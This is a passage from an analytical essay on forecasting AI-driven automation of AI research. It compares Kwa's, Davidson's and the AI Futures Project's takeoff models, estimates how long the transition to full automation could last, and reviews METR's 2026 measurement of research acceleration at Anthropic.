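The two years in the second row come from two corrections. The first adds diminishing returns, which the old model left out. Without them, permanently doubling research labour would have permanently doubled the growth of software efficiency. With them, a tool that never improves gives a company only a fixed head start (see the section before last). The second correction lowers the speed-ups between the present and the superhuman coder. Half of the difference in speed-ups comes from the interpolation bug that titotal's backcast revealed, and the rest comes from the old model's choice of curve.

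Most of the revision therefore came from changes to the model rather than from news about AI. Slower-than-expected progress on one version of the time horizon accounted for only about 0.6 years. Those corrections to AI's early effect were well founded, since they removed known mistakes. But a forecast that can move by years because of such mistakes should have wide error bars. Lifland added a year and a half to the model's median for the AC, partly to allow for errors he hadn't found yet. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), both he and Kokotajlo moved back towards earlier dates, partly because of new time-horizon data.

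### Kwa's two equations

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. Kwa spent about 15 hours on an alternative with eight, which he published in February 2026 as METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. It treats AI research as a single pool of tasks, without separating coding from taste:

growth rate of S = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E_half/(C · S))^v)

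L is the number of staff, C is computing power, and C·S is effective compute. E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves (in the previous section, v stood for the progress multiplier instead). The simulation alternates between the two equations. At each step, effective compute determines the share of tasks automated, staff spread out over the remaining tasks, research speeds up, and the improved software raises effective compute for the next step.

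| Input | Kwa's estimate |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Automated share in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's weight, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined exponent, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Staff | double every year until 2029, then grow 10% a year |
| Computing power | 2.6 times a year until 2029, then slowing from 2 times to 1.25 times between 2030 and 2058 |

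Kwa describes these values as educated guesses based on other models and on asking around. Sampling from the ranges gives a median date of late 2032 for more than 99% automation, though the same note also gives mid-2032. By 2035, research output is typically 300 to 3,000 times what it was.

A rough calculation gives nearly the same date. If AI could do 37.5% of the tasks in January 2026 and 1/v is 2.85, both in the middle of Kwa's ranges, reaching 99% takes about two million times as much effective compute. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year (5 × 2.6), and at that rate the increase would take 5.7 years, until autumn 2031. The planned slowdown in chips and hiring adds about another year. With constant growth, the increase would take three years if 1/v were 1.5 and more than eight if it were 4.2.

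#### How conservative is it?

Kwa made several assumptions that he considered conservative. He assumed that AI never automates all of the research, so people always remain a bottleneck, and that tasks can't substitute for one another at all, so Amdahl's law applies. The original note also listed the absence of faster-than-exponential growth in time horizons, but Kwa removed that item the next day. His model estimates software progress directly instead of using time horizons.

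Other assumptions could make the model's research progress too fast. The model combines labour and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, so a shortage of either can slow research but never cap it. Kwa answers that the ratio between them changes only 10- to 100-fold in the period he models, too little for a ceiling to matter much. He also assumes that there is always enough AI labour for the tasks AI can do. Under Amdahl's law, 99% automation gives the full hundredfold labour multiplier only if AI labour is worth 99 times the human workforce. That seems achievable if a company's chips can do the work of millions of researchers, but less so if the first capable systems are slow and expensive.

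Together, the assumptions make the feedback weak. Close to full automation, the growth rate of software is proportional to S^(αv−β) for a given amount of compute, so the loop gain is αv/β. This is 0.11 at the middle of Kwa's ranges and only 0.78 with the most favourable combination, so software progress can't sustain itself anywhere in his parameter space. The main reason is that his exponent on labour is about 0.2, much lower than Greenblatt's 0.55. But Greenblatt's figure applies to staff who work faster, while Kwa's applies to additional staff, who duplicate some of each other's work. If automation mostly makes researchers faster, Kwa's model understates the feedback.

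Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That conclusion is too strong for a model with guessed inputs that he couldn't test against past data, since AI had automated little before 2025. One of the AI Futures modellers also thought the model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040, and Kwa replied that his overall view was more uncertain than the model's output.

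### Uplift or time horizon?

The original AI Futures Model used METR's time horizon data to place the automation curve. The modellers extrapolated the trend to the horizon they thought an AC would need (their median estimate was about 125 years of human work) and calculated how much effective compute it would take to get there.

Kwa objected that the result depends too heavily on how much easier each doubling of the horizon is than the last, which nobody can measure well. Changing this parameter could move the predicted arrival of the AC from 2028 to 2049. He proposed using uplift, the speed-up that staff get from AI, because it is much more closely related to the automated share than the length of a test task is.

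The AI Futures modeller doubted that uplift would give a narrower range, because so little was known about its current value or trend. Kwa responded with an example in which uplift was 1.6 at the start of 2026, which gives an automated share of 37.5% under Amdahl's law. If the share was at most 20% a year earlier, the logistic curve must be fairly steep, and continuing along it would bring the AC before about 2045, ruling out the latest dates from the time-horizon method.

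The modeller then pointed out that the figure of 1.6, which Kwa had taken from the AI Futures website, was out of date and should have been 1.8. Kwa's method is also sensitive to this small correction. If the logistic curve continued at the same yearly pace, AI would reach 95% automation about 3.9 years after the start of 2026 with an uplift of 1.6, but after 2.7 years with 1.8. Few surveys are precise enough to distinguish those two values. Kwa and the modeller eventually agreed that they needed better data, and that uplift could plausibly be the better anchor by the end of 2026.

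Another commenter objected that removing an uncertain parameter doesn't remove the uncertainty, and that precise models make readers overconfident. Kwa replied that his range for uplift, 1.4 to 2.5, was an educated guess, but so were the assumptions about time horizons. He also argued that a modeller shouldn't widen a range just to match a vaguer overall opinion. His argument is fair if readers know that the range leaves out errors in the model itself.

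By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had come to prefer uplift as an anchor, alongside time horizon and company revenue. The simplest version of this approach assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the AC arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. It would take almost 45 months from a current uplift of 1.04, which he treated as roughly a lower bound.

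Kwa's equations contain the same rule. In his model, the labour multiplier is

1/(1 − f) = 1 + (C · S/E_half)^v

so the multiplier minus 1 grows exponentially whenever effective compute does. The corrected *AI 2027* curve had this shape as well. The middle of Kwa's ranges implies a doubling time of about nine months, and his fastest value of v implies five months, the same as Kokotajlo's estimate. The comparison is loose because Kokotajlo's figure is for coding alone, but it suggests that they disagree mainly about how steep the curve is.

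Kokotajlo based his doubling time partly on two surveys at Anthropic, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months. The first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean from a later survey about a different model, so part of the rise may come from asking different people. The surveys imply a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for the later model, which scored above Anthropic's long-term trend. He chose five months, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought uplift was growing more slowly.

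The three anchors gave similar dates for the AC, which Kokotajlo took as some reason to be more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen results from the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

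The update also dropped the time-horizon method's assumption that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI. That assumption had let the modellers calibrate the model as if AI research were still human-limited. Once AI contributes noticeably, effective compute grows faster than the assumption implies, so each gain in time horizon takes more effective compute than the model estimated. Keeping the assumption would therefore have made the model predict the AC too early.

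### Which results depend on the curve?

The effect of AI's help before full automation differs greatly between the three models. The row for Kwa's model below comes from solving his equations with values in the middle of his ranges, which puts 99% automation at about the start of 2033.

| Model | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | AI doesn't speed up research or the economy | Going from 20% to 100% takes 12 years instead of 5 |
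| AI Futures Model | Return to the older, stronger speed-ups before full coding automation | The superhuman coder arrives about 2 years earlier |
| Kwa's model | Labour multiplier stays at its January 2026 value | 99% automation arrives about 9 months later |

The feedback matters least in Kwa's model because he gives labour a small exponent and assumes chips and staff grow fast anyway. His date depends mainly on v and β. The same automation curve would have a larger effect if labour's exponent were higher or chips stopped growing. A commenter who added bottlenecks to the model found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years, and that the shape of the automation curve and the growth of compute mattered more.

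In Davidson's model, the shape of the curve matters even when its endpoints are fixed. The next table shows the results of applying Amdahl's law to three curves, starting from his 12 years without automation. All three rise from 20% to 100% over the same four orders of magnitude.

| How the automated share rises | Time to cross the gap |
|---|---|
| Reaches 90% by the middle of the gap | 3 years |
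| Rises evenly | 4.8 years |
| Stays at 20% until the middle, then rises evenly | 7.2 years |

Automating tasks early gives the faster research more time to produce results. The transition can therefore be short even with a long tail of difficult tasks, as long as AI takes over most of the work early. The figures exaggerate the differences because they leave out every limit on progress except research labour.

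This curve has much less effect on what happens after full automation. In the AI Futures Model, once the AC arrives, the outcome depends mainly on how fast research taste improves, how quickly ideas get harder to find and how much compute the company adds. Two modellers could disagree by ten years about when the AC will arrive and still agree on the 38% chance that taste alone would make progress accelerate. In Kwa's model, by contrast, people never drop out of the research, so there is no AI-driven regime and v affects the pace of progress indefinitely.

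The extra detail helps most with questions about the order in which AI acquires skills. For predicting the date of 99% automation, Kwa's two equations are about as informative as the larger models, because the same uncertain inputs dominate all of them. But his equations can't represent a company whose AI writes all the code and still chooses experiments badly. The AI Futures Model can, although its assumptions about how AI's research taste improves are based on much less data than those about coding.

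## How long could the transition last, and why does its length matter?

The length of the transition depends on how much AI must improve to go from doing a little of the research to doing all of it, how fast it is improving at the start, and how much partial automation speeds up that improvement.

### A worked example

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as the start of the transition, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOM). If effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year without help from AI, slightly less than the 13-fold yearly growth that Kwa assumed for January 2026, the transition would take four years.

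Now let the progress multiplier rise exponentially from 1 to 10 across the gap. The first OOM takes nine months, the second five, the third three and the last only seven weeks, for a total of about 1.6 years. If M is the multiplier at the end of the gap, the general formula is

time = (gap / starting pace) × (1 − 1/M) / ln M

The table applies it to gaps of 1, 4 and 8 OOM, still with a starting pace of 1 OOM a year.

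| Gap | No help from AI | M = 3 | M = 10 | M = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 OOM | 1 year | 7 months | 5 months | 3 months |
| 4 OOM | 4 years | 2.4 years | 1.6 years | 10 months |
| 8 OOM | 8 years | 4.9 years | 3.1 years | 1.7 years |

The transition takes twice as long if the gap doubles or the starting pace halves. The final multiplier, M, matters less because AI reaches it only near the end of the transition. Raising M from 10 to 100 shortens the transition by less than half.

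The formula's speed estimate is optimistic because it assumes that AI speeds up all progress, including the part that comes from buying more chips. If that part accounts for half of the starting pace and AI doesn't speed it up, the four-OOM crossing takes 2.1 years instead of 1.6.

It also leaves out diminishing returns. With AI's help, a company reaches harder ideas sooner, before it has the extra people and chips to deal with them. If all progress comes from software and λ = 1, the crossing takes 2.6 years with returns to research (r) of 2, and 3.1 years with r = 1. At r = 1, a multiplier that climbs to 10 saves less than a year.

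### What keeps the transition from being sudden

In the example, the last order of magnitude takes seven weeks, less than the roughly three months needed to train a new leading model. A company would therefore have to make the last improvements by fine-tuning or otherwise refining a model it already had. A transition of a few weeks would require either a very small gap or a single training run that crosses most of it.

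The gap in training compute between AI that can do 20% of human tasks and AI that can do all of them could be small. One argument for this, in Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post about his report, compares human and chimpanzee brains. Human brains have about three times as many synapses, and making an AI model three times as large usually takes about ten times as much training compute, because the larger model also needs more data. If chimpanzees couldn't do even 20% of human tasks, a tenfold increase in training compute might be enough to take AI from below 20% to 100%.

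This argument, like Davidson's argument from human brain sizes, doesn't account for how uneven AI's abilities are. The more varied the tasks, the longer it may take to automate the last of them. Davidson's historical example is that machines may have taken over more than 80% of the work people did in 1700, mostly in farming, by methods that didn't bring them close to doing the rest. He expects AI to be relatively good at tasks with plenty of training data, answers that are easy to check and mistakes that do little harm. This describes much of coding but not choosing a research direction.

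Training data is especially hard to get for long tasks. An AI can attempt a ten-minute coding task thousands of times a day and learn from the results. But if it is learning which three-month research projects are worth starting, it has to wait three months to find out whether a choice was good. Running many projects at once provides more examples but doesn't shorten the wait, and it uses more computing power. Forethought expects automation to be more gradual where tasks take a long time or the data doesn't exist yet.

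The comparison with 1700 is weak evidence for a large gap, because nobody designed ploughs and tractors to be generally capable. This comparison and the chimpanzee one mainly explain why Davidson's range for the gap is so wide.

### Published estimates

Published estimates of the length use different endpoints:

| Source | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, whole economy | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | 100% | 10% chance of under 3 months, 25% under 1 year, 50% under 3 years, 80% under 10 years |
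| Davidson, AI R&D only | AI can automate 20% of AI R&D | 100% | 10% under 1 year, 30% under 3 years, 70% under 10 years |
| Forethought | 1% more AIs has 1/10 of the effect of 1% more humans | 9/10 | Anything from months to decades |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated Coder | Artificial superintelligence | 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |

Davidson's numbers assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2100, and he calls them "not robust", meaning that new arguments could easily change them. His median of about three years is for the whole economy. He expects AI to take over AI R&D earlier than other work, so when the economy-wide period begins, AI may already do 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI R&D and make that R&D 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. Measuring from when AI can do 20% of AI R&D gives an earlier start and includes more of the slow, early progress.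 The median for the transition from human-limited to AI-driven research is therefore somewhere between three and ten years.

The estimates also depend on how hard AGI is to build. If Davidson's median training requirement were about 10^31 operations instead of 10^36, his probabilities for the whole economy would rise to 40% for a transition of under a year, 70% for under three years and 90% for under ten. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years is probably assuming a lower requirement than his and should also expect a shorter transition.

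In Kwa's model for METR, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on how easily better AI turns into more automation. With the middle value, going from 20% to 99% takes 7.4 orders of magnitude (OOM), compared with Davidson's four. However, Kwa is describing AI research and Davidson the whole economy. AI would have passed 20% in early 2025 and would reach 99% around the start of 2033, about eight years later. With the value that makes automation easiest, the same increase in automation takes 3.9 OOM, almost the same as Davidson's figure. The model never reaches 100%, and going from 99% to 99.9% would take another 2.9 OOM with the middle value, so the choice of endpoint can change the transition's length by years.

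The AI Futures Project measures a different interval. It starts when AI can do all of a company's coding, late in the transition, and ends with superintelligence, well after AI has taken over all the research. The probabilities in the table come from Eli Lifland's parameters. He raised these probabilities to 30% for under a year and 60% for under three years, mainly because the model leaves out automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. The interval can be long even if the rest of the transition is short, for example if AI coders arrive well before AI with good research taste. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's earlier forecast, the gap between a superhuman coder and a superhuman AI researcher was only about five months.

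Forethought's range is not a forecast. It illustrates that the definition of the transition leaves its length almost completely open.

### A longer transition can bring full automation sooner

Suppose full automation needs 8 OOM more effective compute than today, and progress without AI's help is 1 OOM a year. With a gap of 4 OOM, AI starts to help after four years. The transition then takes 1.6 years if the multiplier rises to 10, so full automation arrives after 5.6 years. With a gap of 2 OOM, AI starts to help after six years and the transition takes 0.8 years, so full automation arrives after 6.8 years. The smaller gap makes the transition 0.8 years shorter but delays full automation by 1.2 years.

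Davidson found almost the same trade-off in his full simulation. When he kept the difficulty of AGI fixed, shortening the transition by two years delayed full automation by three years. AGI arrived earlier with Martin's smooth curves than with the hard switch for the same reason.

This result applies only if the requirement for full automation stays the same. If AGI is easier to build than expected, there is less room for a large gap between the requirements for partial and full automation, so full automation comes sooner and the transition is shorter. Across possible scenarios, early automation can therefore go together with fast progress. In the AI Futures Model, 17% of all simulations have feedback from research taste at least as strong as in the *AI 2027* forecast, compared with 35% of those in which a superhuman coder arrives in 2027.

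The two patterns are easy to confuse. Someone who learns that AGI is easier than expected should expect an earlier date and a shorter transition. Someone who learns that AI started helping with research earlier than expected, but learns nothing new about the difficulty of AGI, should expect a longer transition that ends sooner.

### The chips and software at the end

The transition's length also affects how the AI-driven regime begins. A company can reach the same effective compute with many chips and mediocre software or fewer chips and better software. A longer transition leaves more time to buy chips.

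If computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa assumes until 2029, it grows about 4.5-fold in a crossing of 1.6 years and 46-fold in one of four years. If both crossings cover the same four orders of magnitude, the slower one ends with about ten times as much computing power and software that is a tenth as efficient. The company could run roughly as many AI researchers in either case, if the same software improvements reduce the computing power needed both to train AI and to run it. But after the slower crossing it would have ten times as much computing power for experiments and would have used up fewer of the easy ideas, so AI-driven research would probably start out faster.

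In the AI Futures Project's post, Daniel Kokotajlo similarly suggests that late arrival in general could lead to an extremely fast takeoff. A great deal of computing power would have accumulated by then, and the first methods to reach the necessary level might use it inefficiently, leaving a lot of room for improvement. In the model itself, however, later arrival goes with slower takeoff, and Kokotajlo wasn't sure which was right. Davidson estimates that if nobody can train AGI by about 2035, there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies of the best AI systems.

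How much of the speed-up comes during the transition also matters. Forethought cites very speculative estimates that automating software research would at first make progress 2 to 20 times as fast, as the equivalent of millions of researchers replaced a few hundred people at a leading company. In a gradual transition, a company would reach that pace in steps and could observe the effects of each, whereas in an abrupt one, most of the increase would come within a few months. Even if the final pace were the same, an abrupt transition would give managers and governments much less experience of fast AI research before they had to deal with the full speed-up.

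### Christiano's test

Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, which Martin and Erdil applied to their models, measures economic output instead of research. To pass, world output has to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and over an eight-year period before it first doubles in two. World output now grows by a little under 3% a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. An eight-year doubling means growth of about 9% a year, a four-year doubling about 19%, and a one-year doubling 100%. A slow takeoff would therefore include several years of very fast growth before growth becomes faster still.

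"Slow" can be misleading here. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* used "slow" for a takeoff that lasts decades or centuries, and "moderate" for one that lasts months or years. A takeoff could easily be slow by Christiano's test and moderate by Bostrom's.

The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano's reasoning as partly common sense. If someone can build an impressive machine today, someone could probably have built a slightly worse but still useful one a little earlier. An AI that could double the economy in a year should therefore have predecessors that could double it in four.

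If AI output simply adds to human output, it has to roughly triple every year to fail the test. A commenter on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considered this case. If human output stays at 100, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 100, because the total then rises from 200 to 400. Four years earlier, AI output was just over 1 and the total was about 101. The total almost doubled in those four years, so this case narrowly fails the test, and a little growth in human output would be enough to pass it.

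The dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is close to a tripling of AI output each year. If AI output grew 2.5-fold a year, the economy would almost triple in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If AI output grew fourfold a year, the economy would grow by only about 50% in those four years, and takeoff would be fast. The AI Futures Project put the revenue growth of leading AI companies at about 4.1-fold a year in late 2025. If that continued until AI revenue matched the rest of the economy, takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test even though AI output had grown smoothly. Such sustained growth is doubtful, since fast-growing industries have always slowed down long before that point. Revenue is also a poor measure of what AI adds to output.

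### Research may change before the economy does

The calculation assumes that companies use AI for a job as soon as it can do it. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that AI companies work first and steadily on automating AI research, because it speeds up everything they do afterwards, and leave other jobs until later. A teacher or a novelist may therefore notice little for years and then see AI improve abruptly. The essay predicts a year or two in which public AI models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research.

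The essay makes an important exception for other work that companies automate to earn money or attract investors. This exception could be large, because chips are expensive and revenue helps pay for them. Even so, a company can earn a lot by software industry standards without noticeably affecting world output. Davidson gives a 15% chance that AI will contribute less than $3 trillion a year outside AI research before an AI system exists that could disempower humanity. Three trillion dollars was about 3% of the world economy when he wrote. He doesn't put the chance higher because he thinks AI could earn that much by doing only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expects it to be able to do more than 60% before it becomes that dangerous.

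Delays in adopting AI could leave the wider economy further behind AI research. Davidson expects the share of the economy's tasks that AI is able to do to rise from 20% to 100% in about three years. But he expects AI's actual use to take about ten years to spread from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, if AI systems do what their developers intend. He expects workers to resist, regulators to be cautious, and organisations to change slowly. He expects much shorter delays in AI research, where the developers are also the users.

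This makes Christiano's test a poor guide to the transition in research. If AI spread through the economy over ten years, output could pass the test with a four-year doubling even though AI had taken over research in a single year. Output could also fail the test after a decade-long research transition, if adoption were slow at first and superhuman AI then quickly overcame the obstacles. A government that relies on GDP to detect faster AI research could find out years late.

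### Thresholds set at full automation

AI companies use their own tests to decide when automated research requires stronger precautions. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that catastrophic risk from automated R&D was very low because Claude Opus 4.6, its leading model at the time, was not close to fully automating research. METR published a critical assessment in May 2026, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

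The review objects that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results, while people only set the overall direction, AI progress could still speed up enormously and lead to the dangers described in Anthropic's report.

The objection is sound, and the earlier formulas indicate roughly how much it matters. If setting the direction takes a tenth of researchers' time and AI does the other 90% of the work, research would run about 3.5 times as fast under Amdahl's law and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55. It would still not have crossed a threshold that requires AI to do 100% of the work.

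METR also criticised the evidence that the model was far from full automation. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a probability below 50%, so employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero. Five people initially chose a different answer. Anthropic contacted them, and four then said the chance was below 50%, while one never answered the question directly. METR thought such follow-ups could push people towards reassuring answers, though it had no reason to believe Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

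Even so, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. It objected to Anthropic's reasoning, which could give the wrong answer for a more capable model. It recommended that Anthropic also track earlier signs of acceleration, such as the growth of algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs.

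A threshold based on speed would leave more time to respond than one set at full automation, which leaves none under any curve. In the worked example with a four-OOM gap, AI doubles the pace of progress after about ten months. Full automation follows eight months later, or about two years later if r = 1 and ideas get harder to find. These periods depend on the chosen curve. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 discusses speed. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company thinks AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

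## Where in the transition is AI research now?

In October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. If that's right, at least one company is well into the transition, although people still lead most of its research. The public can't check most of the key evidence.

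### METR's measurement at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of AI use, and about 15 interviews with staff. It withheld a few things it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

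The published case for a doubling relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both indexes estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, then give every model a single score. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version includes about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match the public ones.

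METR found that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the later trend as 29 points a year, which makes the earlier one about 15. The 1.9 figure is similar to a progress multiplier, but it compares two periods rather than research with and without AI.

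METR's overall judgement is less precise than that interval, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

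Anthropic's own estimates are similar. According to the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card it published with Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Three of those models finished training between July and October. These estimates do little to confirm one another because they use the same index and many of the same models.

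METR also listed reasons its estimate could be wrong. AECI mostly covers tasks with easily checked answers, and models may be improving more slowly at messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast by comparison. However, some growth rates rose further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated real-world gains.

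The slow baseline is a serious concern. Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with the leading models. Epoch AI, which tracks public models from all developers, reports a single growth rate for the best score since September 2024, 14 points a year, with no doubling in late 2025. Its data exclude unreleased models such as Anthropic's three, so they could miss a recent acceleration, but they are still a reason not to apply the 1.9 figure to the whole industry.

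### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI's share of the increase would bring it to 1.8 times its earlier level. If the overall pace is instead 1.9 times its earlier level, AI's share would bring it to about 1.7 times. Both figures are progress multipliers in the sense the models use. But the 80% applies only to October 2026, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

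METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but growth in staff, data or compute for experiments could have. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam cites, found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings could be true if the extra money went mostly into things other than training runs. In that case, the 80% figure would probably be too high, unless most of the extra money was spent on running AI researchers.

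Readers can't settle this from the published report. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public and removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the missing parts include METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI. Even with access to the redacted evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers were unsure how to interpret it.

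Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it was hard to say by how much. He promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

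According to Mowshowitz, METR's researchers did not anticipate a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. This is one reason to take METR's conclusion seriously, since a result that researchers expected would deserve more suspicion. Still, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports disagreements within METR's team, and the 80% figure remains a guess.

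### The labour multiplier behind a doubled pace

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report, uses three steps to estimate the labour multiplier behind a doubled pace:

1. Part of AI progress comes from larger training runs, so algorithmic progress has to go perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra uses 2 to 3, because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
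2. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the labour multiplier is the square of that, or 4 to 9.
3. Because ideas get harder to find, the labour multiplier has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, so by now it may be around 10.

Anthropic's employees gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, roughly double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual gains don't add up to a gain for the company. The match with Cotra's estimate therefore doesn't confirm it.

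The result also depends heavily on the progress multiplier. Suppose a third of progress comes from larger training runs, as Greenblatt assumes. If AI makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast, algorithmic progress is 2.2 times as fast, and squaring it gives a labour multiplier of almost 5. At the low end of METR's range, where the overall pace is 1.3 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the labour multiplier is slightly below 2. (Both figures leave out Cotra's third step.)

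Whether the transition has started therefore depends partly on the definition. Of the two labour multipliers, 5 and 2, only the first exceeds Greenblatt's threshold of 3. Under Amdahl's law, these multipliers correspond to automated shares of about 80% and 50%. Both exceed Davidson's starting point of 20% for AI R&D, so by his definition Anthropic is in the transition even on METR's cautious figures.

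### What companies report about automation

Anthropic published its own measure of automation, the R&D Automation Index, in September 2026. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the index depends partly on how well Claude judges its own contribution.

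This is probably the closest published figure to the automated share, f, but the two can differ a lot. The 26% leaves out the time people save when Claude only assists them. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the speed-up comes from such assistance, not from fully autonomous work, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. The time saved through assistance could raise f well above 26%, but the time people spend supervising the work Claude leads lowers it.

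The index has risen so fast that two readings are little help in predicting its path. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. If it followed a logistic curve through the two readings, 1% and 26%, it would reach 99% around the end of May 2027.

OpenAI has reported less that fits directly into a model. Its system card of 17 November rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to *2027*, a personal blog post by therandomarchivist. Such a rating shows that a model passed a company's threshold, but it can't be converted into f or a multiplier. OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents is easier to use, and it was doubling roughly every month in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. This bears on the *amount* of AI labour, which in a model with weak links can rise a thousandfold while research speeds up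 much less.

### Short tasks and rejected papers

The best evidence that AI research is not yet nearly automated comes from OpenAI and Google. Both companies have published how often their models complete real internal tasks of different lengths. Naam calculates that the models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools.

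Projections from ECI scores and METR's time-horizon benchmark give task lengths of between six and nine hours, 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap arises because METR measured how long a generally skilled programmer needs, and a specialist in the particular code might be up to ten times faster. That leaves at least a threefold gap, which Naam attributes to the messiness of real work.

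These figures, like OpenAI's earlier ones, are evidence about how far away full automation is. They are consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic, where staff attribute most of the speed-up to AI assistance.

The trend is harder to reconcile with fast acceleration. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could do at 80% success grew much more slowly than the forecasts implied. If research keeps speeding up because models improve, the models should also become noticeably better at research tasks. But OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's, and Google's data cover only one period. Naam also criticises Anthropic for not publishing comparable data, which is fair because such data would test METR's conclusion directly.

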